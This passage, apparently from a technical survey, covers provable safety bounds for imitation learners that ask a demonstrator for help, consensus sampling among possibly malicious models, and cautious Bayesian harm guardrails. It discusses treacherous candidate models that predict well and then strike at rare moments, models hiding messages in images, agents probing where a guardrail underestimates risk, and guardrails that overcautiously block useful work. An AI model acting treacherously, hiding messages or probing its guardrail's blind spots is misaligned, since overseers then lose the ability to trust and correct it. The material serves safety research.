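4. If the kept candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the missing probability, θ, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

The careful administrator (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the careless one (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) have equal prior weights, and α = 0.01. The minimum probabilities for the three actions are 0.45, 0.45 and 0, so θ is 0.1. The mixture would delete the database in 5% of first faults, whereas this learner never deletes it and asks for help in 10%. Each answer from the real administrator lowers the careless candidate's relative weight by a tenth. After 44 answers, or about 440 faults, its share is below 1% and the learner drops it. θ is then zero, so the learner stops asking for help.

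The rule also handles the rival that differs from the administrator only during power failures. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both candidates stay in the set. They agree on every ordinary fault, so the learner doesn't ask for help while the power is on. When the power fails, the careful candidate gives deletion a probability of zero and the rival gives zero to everything else. All three minimums are zero, so θ is 1 and the administrator handles the fault. If the rival had a weight of a millionth, the learner would ignore it and copy the careful candidate, which doesn't delete anything either.

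### At most 1 + θ times as likely

The total probability of an action a is the learner's own minimum plus the chance that the demonstrator chooses a when asked. If the true demonstrator is among the kept candidates, the minimum cannot exceed d(a|h), so

m(a|h) = min ν(a|h) + θ·d(a|h) ≤ (1 + θ)·d(a|h)

where the minimum runs over the kept candidates ν. This is the multiplicative bound that log loss cannot supply, and it amounts to capping the max-divergence at ln(1 + θ) for each action. Since θ is at most 1, no action becomes more than twice as likely as it was under the demonstrator, and an action with probability zero keeps it.

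The factor can reach 1 + θ. For example, if the rival to the careful administrator were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the minimums would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and θ would be 0.2. The learner would then restart with probability 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.6, which is 1.2 times the administrator's 0.5.

The factors multiply over a run, and their product can become enormous even when the learner behaves exactly like the administrator. In the example with the careless candidate, the learner matches the administrator throughout, because 0.45 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.5, but 440 faults at θ = 0.1 still give a product of 1.1^440, or about 10^18. A useful bound for long runs therefore depends on how much the learner asks for help in total.

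### Five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability. Let |A| be the number of available actions, let T be the event that the true demonstrator stays in the kept set at every step, and let

s = |A| · α^-3 · ( 24/w(d) + 12 )

Theorem 1 limits the questions by showing that the expected sum of θ³ over the learner's lifetime is at most s. Questions therefore become rare, though they need not stop. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the learner would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

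By Theorem 2, T has probability at least 1 − α/w(d). This follows from the Ville bound on the demonstrator's posterior weight, because a candidate with weight at least α always stays in the set.

**Theorem 3** concerns accuracy. Let g be the sum over actions of the gaps between the learner's minimums and the demonstrator's probabilities. Given T, and with α below w(d), the expected sum of g³ over all steps is at most s/(1 − α/w(d)). This holds because the gaps add up to exactly θ when no minimum exceeds the true probability.

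**Theorem 4** bounds reverse KL over the first t steps, again given T:

KL(m||d) ≤ s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w(d))² − ln(1 − α/w(d))

The average per step tends to zero, because t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t.

**Theorem 5** bounds the probability that an event B happens within t steps while T holds:

m(B and T) ≤ t²s / ( ln( t²s/(27p) ) − 3 ln ln( 1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3 ) )³

The cap goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³.

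Theorems 4 and 5 also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. If customers react differently when they hear that a machine restarted the service, the learner can't ensure that events unfold as usual.

These results do not assume that the world restarts, unlike most imitation theory. Earlier proofs covered repeated episodes, where a driving system that crashes starts the next episode with a new car.

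### A bound in the right direction, but hardly usable

Suppose the true administrator has a prior weight of 0.01, α is 10^-4, and there are ten actions. Then s = 10 · 10^12 · 2,412, or about 2.4 × 10^16. Theorem 5 gives a cap below 1 only if

p < e^( −(t²s)^(1/3) )

For a single step, the exponent is about −289,000, so p must be below roughly 10^-125,000. For a thousand steps, the exponent is a hundred times larger in magnitude. No event that people worry about is known to be that improbable.

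A cruder argument gives a far better bound here. Each step at most doubles the ratio, so m(B and T) is at most 2^t · p, or 2p for one step. The requirement in Theorem 5 becomes weaker than the one from this doubling argument only after about 7 × 10^16 steps, which is more than two billion years at one action per second. The theorem proves that rare events stay rare in the limit, which no result for log loss does, but it provides no usable number for a particular system.

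The inequality behind it can provide one. A developer could keep a running product of the factors 1 + θ and let the demonstrator handle every step at which the product would pass a chosen limit C. The demonstrator's own actions add nothing to the ratio, so for every event

b ≤ C·p + α/w(d)

With C = 2, the learner in the careless-candidate example would share the work for seven faults and then leave every fault to the administrator until the careless candidate dropped out, after about 50 faults in all. It would ask about as many questions as before, but would ask them at the start. Where new disagreements keep appearing, the learner could take up much more of the demonstrator's time, and Theorem 1 is too loose to give a useful limit on how much.

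The last term, α/w(d), is additive. In the numerical example it is 1%, so the proven cap is 1% even for an event that the administrator never causes. The developer chooses this term in advance, unlike the additive term for log loss. Lowering it to one in a billion requires setting α to 10^-11, which multiplies s by 10^21. It also requires knowing w(d), and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on estimating w(d).

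They acknowledge that these constants are large. Because α must be well below w(d), the bounds effectively grow with the fourth power of 1/w(d). For a demonstrator who takes 100 bits to describe, with α at a hundredth of w(d) and ten actions, s is about 6 × 10^128. The Bayesian mixture's total forward KL for the same demonstrator is at most 69.3 nats. They do not know whether a better proof could narrow the gap.

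One suggestion is for the learner to ask many consecutive questions first and treat the resulting posterior as its new prior. How well this works depends on the rival models. If half of them confidently predict the wrong action at a step, the demonstrator's weight nearly doubles in that step. But the weight rises slowly if each rival is wrong at a different step and matches the demonstrator otherwise, because the rivals are then eliminated one at a time.

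### The travel agency

Their one demonstration is a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each choice to come out "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four choices for each, there are 3^12, or 531,441, candidate demonstrators. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities than under the client's own.

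With α = 10^-14, the learner asked an average of 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight contain a request, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of the requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the probability of one particular recommendation for the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the kept candidates, and the learner used the lowest value, 0.11.

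If the prior was uniform, Theorem 1 caps the sum of θ³ at about 2 × 10^50. The expected number of questions is the sum of θ, which can't be smaller than the sum of θ³, and it was around 487. So the algorithm can perform far better than its guarantee. But this example is an easy one, because the true agent is on the list and no candidate changes its behaviour in a rare context.

The learner may fail to ask for help if the true demonstrator is not on its list of candidates. Suppose that every candidate it keeps would delete the database in a power failure. Because they all agree, the learner deletes it without asking. Disagreement reveals uncertainty only if at least one kept candidate behaves as the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability, the assumption that the list includes the true demonstrator, is infeasible in many settings. They consider it plausible that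 an event stays rare if it is rare under the best approximation on the list, but they do not prove this.

### A pessimistic base policy

In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues use the minimums as the base policy for reinforcement learning, in place of the ordinary Bayesian mixture. Write u(a|h) for the minimum over the kept candidates. While the true demonstrator is in the set, u(a|h) ≤ d(a|h) for every action, and therefore

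KL(π||u) = Σ π ln(π/u) ≥ Σ π ln(π/d) = KL(π||d)

So any policy π within a given budget of u is within the same budget of the real demonstrator. This is their Theorem 4, and the line above is essentially the whole proof. If the demonstrator never does something, u gives it zero probability, and any policy within a finite budget of u must avoid it too.

The result makes the imperfect imitator as good a reference as the demonstrator, but no better. As the earlier calculation showed, an optimiser with a 20-nat budget measured from the administrator can still make a one-in-a-trillion deletion likely.

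Pessimism also uses up the budget, even when the policy does nothing unusual. While the careless candidate remains in the set, u is (0.45, 0.45, 0), and a policy identical to the careful administrator's has a divergence of ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105 nats, at every fault. It would exhaust the 20-nat budget after about 190 faults. In the power failure every minimum is zero, so any policy that acts has infinite divergence. The optimiser must therefore be allowed to do nothing, and should ideally have a person to ask for help when it does.

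No one can yet run this method on a large model. Cohen and colleagues say that finding a tractable approximation is an open question, and they report no experiment with one. One substitute is to train several networks and take the minimum of their predictions. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where the outcome could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

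Robotics researchers have built cruder systems that ask for help, and Cohen and colleagues review several of them in the 2022 paper. Zhang and Cho's simulated driver (2017) asks for help when a separate model predicts a large error. Menda and colleagues (2019) hand control to the demonstrator when the imitators in an ensemble disagree enough. Hoque and colleagues (2021) keep the human in control until the expected error falls below a second, lower threshold, because people prefer to answer several questions in a row rather than at scattered times. All of these experiments use environments that restart.

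### How many questions would it take?

Michael Cohen presented the 2022 algorithm on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Inner alignment is the problem of keeping a trained system from containing a process with goals of its own. Here, such a process would be a candidate that predicts well for a long time in order to make one harmful prediction later. Commenters on the post called such candidates malign or treacherous.

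Paul Christiano replied with a hard case. Suppose there are N candidates of equal weight, one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong candidates predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong candidate predicts a different action and the rest predict the correct one. The decisions all look alike to the learner, so it has to ask at all N. The number of questions grows as 1/w(d), and Christiano thought w(d) was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a real person.

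Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that his own proven bound was worse, but he thought the case was preposterous as a model of real data. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he argued, at least half of the rivals with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as observations keep eliminating rivals at that rate, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(d). Christiano agreed that this would hold for a while, but said a theorem must cover the later phase, when only capable rivals are left.

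Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, then sketched an algorithm for that phase. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a deterministic demonstrator. The true candidate has a prior weight of at least δ, and the malign candidates together have at most ε. At each decision, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the unrefuted candidates that predict 0 and 1.

- If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or p₁ is zero, the learner chooses 0.
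- If p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than ε, or p₀ is zero, it chooses 1.
- Otherwise it asks.

When one side leads by more than ε, the malign candidates can't have decided the vote, so the learner does what the benign candidates alone would have chosen. When it asks, the two sides are nearly equal, and the answer rules out candidates with about half of the remaining weight. That can happen only about log(1/ε) times before the remaining weight is near ε. After that, each answer rules out at least one candidate of weight δ or more, which can happen about ε/δ times. The learner therefore asks O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ) questions in total.

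With ε = 10^-6 and δ = 10^-9, this comes to roughly 1,000 questions, compared with a billion for 1/δ. Christiano agreed that the algorithm solves the problem for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, he expected something like ε²/δ² questions, which would be a million here. Cohen was less sure that extending the result to them would be easy, since probabilities of error can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity.

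The approach now depends on ε/δ, the weight of malign candidates relative to the true one, and Christiano and Cohen disagreed about how large it is. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2^100 or more. He argued that if models take a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising for the honest one to need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the honest model is shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also determine when to deviate from it. Christiano answered that a part can take longer to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

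Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous candidates would strike. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same few important moments, where a single question would expose them all. Christiano thought competent ones would avoid moments when the learner was likely to ask, and would spread out their attempts.

Other comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* concerned real networks. Evan Hubinger at first objected that the paper assumed the problem away, then withdrew the objection and said he was more excited about the work. He still doubted that it would transfer, because gradient descent produces one network instead of a ranked list of candidates. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, so their agreement would be weak evidence of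 safety. Kosoy hoped to use infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning with incomplete models, for cases where the truth is missing from the list. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether that would work.

### Keeping only what independent models would also produce

Other researchers have obtained multiplicative bounds by comparing models, without a demonstrator who answers questions. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the probability that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. They compared the model with "safe" models, chosen so that for every protected work at least one was trained without it. A model is near access-free if, for each protected work, its outputs are not much more likely than under a safe model trained without that work.

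*VA3* (2023) restates one version of their procedure. Draw a response y from the model p, and accept it only if log₂( p(y)/q(y) ) ≤ k for every safe model q. Every accepted response is then at most 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. Dividing by the acceptance rate, ν, gives

probability of infringing ≤ (2^k/ν) · (the safe model's probability of infringing)

With k = 3 and half of all responses accepted, the factor is 16. If the safe model would coincidentally write something close to a protected poem once in a trillion responses, the filtered model would do so at most 16 times in a trillion.

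The guarantee needs a model that had no access to the protected work. *SoK* (2023) notes that the basic version assumes the work occurs only once in the training data, although Vyas and colleagues also extend it to repeated works. It adds that the rule can forbid too much, because a model that never saw a book can hardly answer questions about its plot, and so neither can a near access-free model. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying, for instance when a user's prompt draws on the work's unprotected ideas. The guarantee also applies only to each prompt separately, not to many prompts together.

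Avoided events pose a further difficulty. Removing a poem from the training data removes the main reason a model would produce it. But a deletion that the administrator never performed is already missing from the data, and the imitator's probability for it comes from hedging. Models trained with log loss on separate parts of the record may all hedge in the same way.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to collections in which some models may be malicious. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm runs for up to R rounds. In each round it picks a model at random, draws a response y from it, and accepts y with probability

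(average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to y) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. For every set U of unsafe responses, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the probability of drawing y is the denominator above, so the probability of drawing and accepting it is the numerator. The numerator is at most the average probability that any s of the models assign to y, including the s safest. Summing over U and the R rounds gives the bound.

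Suppose two imitators of the administrator delete the database once in a billion faults and otherwise split evenly between two other actions. A third imitator takes each of those two actions with probability 0.35 and deletes the database with probability 0.3. Picking an imitator at random leads to a deletion in 10% of faults. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and three rounds caps the deletion rate at three in a billion. It abstains in 15% of faults if it runs for one round and in 0.3% if it runs for three.

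With s = 1 and a single round, consensus sampling returns y with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and abstains otherwise. This is the pessimistic learner's rule, with abstention in place of a question, and it has the same weakness: one model that disagrees with the rest can block every action. The pessimistic learner admits models by how well they predicted the demonstrator, while consensus sampling relies on the developer's belief that s of the models are safe. If all three imitators delete in 1% of faults, three rounds of consensus sampling cap the deletion rate at 3%.

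Kalai and colleagues tested the method on hidden messages. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images with the model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its image. With one, two, three and four rounds, the algorithm abstained on 37%, 23%, 10% and 0% of the prompts, and it never returned an image with a hidden number. With only 30 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of returning such an image is 12%. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources had identical distributions. In that case the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the results are compatible with those predictions.

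Separately trained language models overlap much less. When a majority of the models are safe, abstention falls exponentially with R, at a rate that depends on their overlap, the total probability they share. Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap may shrink exponentially with length for long texts, and they note that experiments by Vyas and colleagues found very little of it even between benign models. Kalai's group expects better results for short or tightly specified answers, which would include a choice among three administrative commands but not a long program.

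A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to abstain less. In one version, if R rounds fail, the algorithm half the time returns a candidate it had rejected, chosen according to the probability the models gave it. The proof above doesn't cover these outputs. With the three imitators and three rounds, all three rejected candidates are deletions once in 1,000 faults, so this version would delete the database about once in 2,000 faults.

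### Cautious estimates of harm

The methods so far are based on whether a trusted policy would act in a certain way. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead considers how likely an action is to cause harm. Its candidates are theories of the world, each giving a probability of harm for every proposed action. A guardrail blocks an action if the estimated risk is above a threshold.

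A plain Bayesian estimate averages the theories' predictions, weighted by how likely each theory is. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.9 gives a restart during a power failure a 0.1% chance of corrupting the database, and another with a weight of 0.1 gives it a 50% chance. The average is 5.1%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold lets the restart through. If the less likely theory is true, the real risk is 50%.

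The cautious guardrail keeps a set of plausible theories by the same α rule as the pessimistic learner and uses the highest risk under any of them, which here is 50%. If α is below δ·w, where w is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this maximum for any action. The proof again relies on the true theory staying in the set.

A weaker version does not use the set. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its risk, takes the largest product, and divides by δ·w. With δ and w both at 0.01, the product of 0.05 in the example becomes 500, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that the theory with the largest product eventually gives a valid upper bound without any division, but they do not say how much data that takes.

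The guardrails were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent tries to earn a high reward, but a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the episode. There are 1,024 possible reward rules, and an episode lasts at most 25 steps. Over 10,000 episodes, a small α made the cautious guardrail reject almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion and earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often caused an explosion. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions. With a uniform prior, the theorem applies only if α is below about 0.001, where the guardrail is overcautious.

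The threshold matters as well. Even a guardrail that used the true reward rule let the agent die often at a threshold of 10%, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, dies 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as dangerous, so the guardrail may keep blocking useful work. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe actions could help, though the method would then rely on a demonstrator again. The theorem also assumes exact posterior weights, while a practical system would estimate them with a neural network. An agent that proposes actions until one passes could then learn where the network underestimates the risk.
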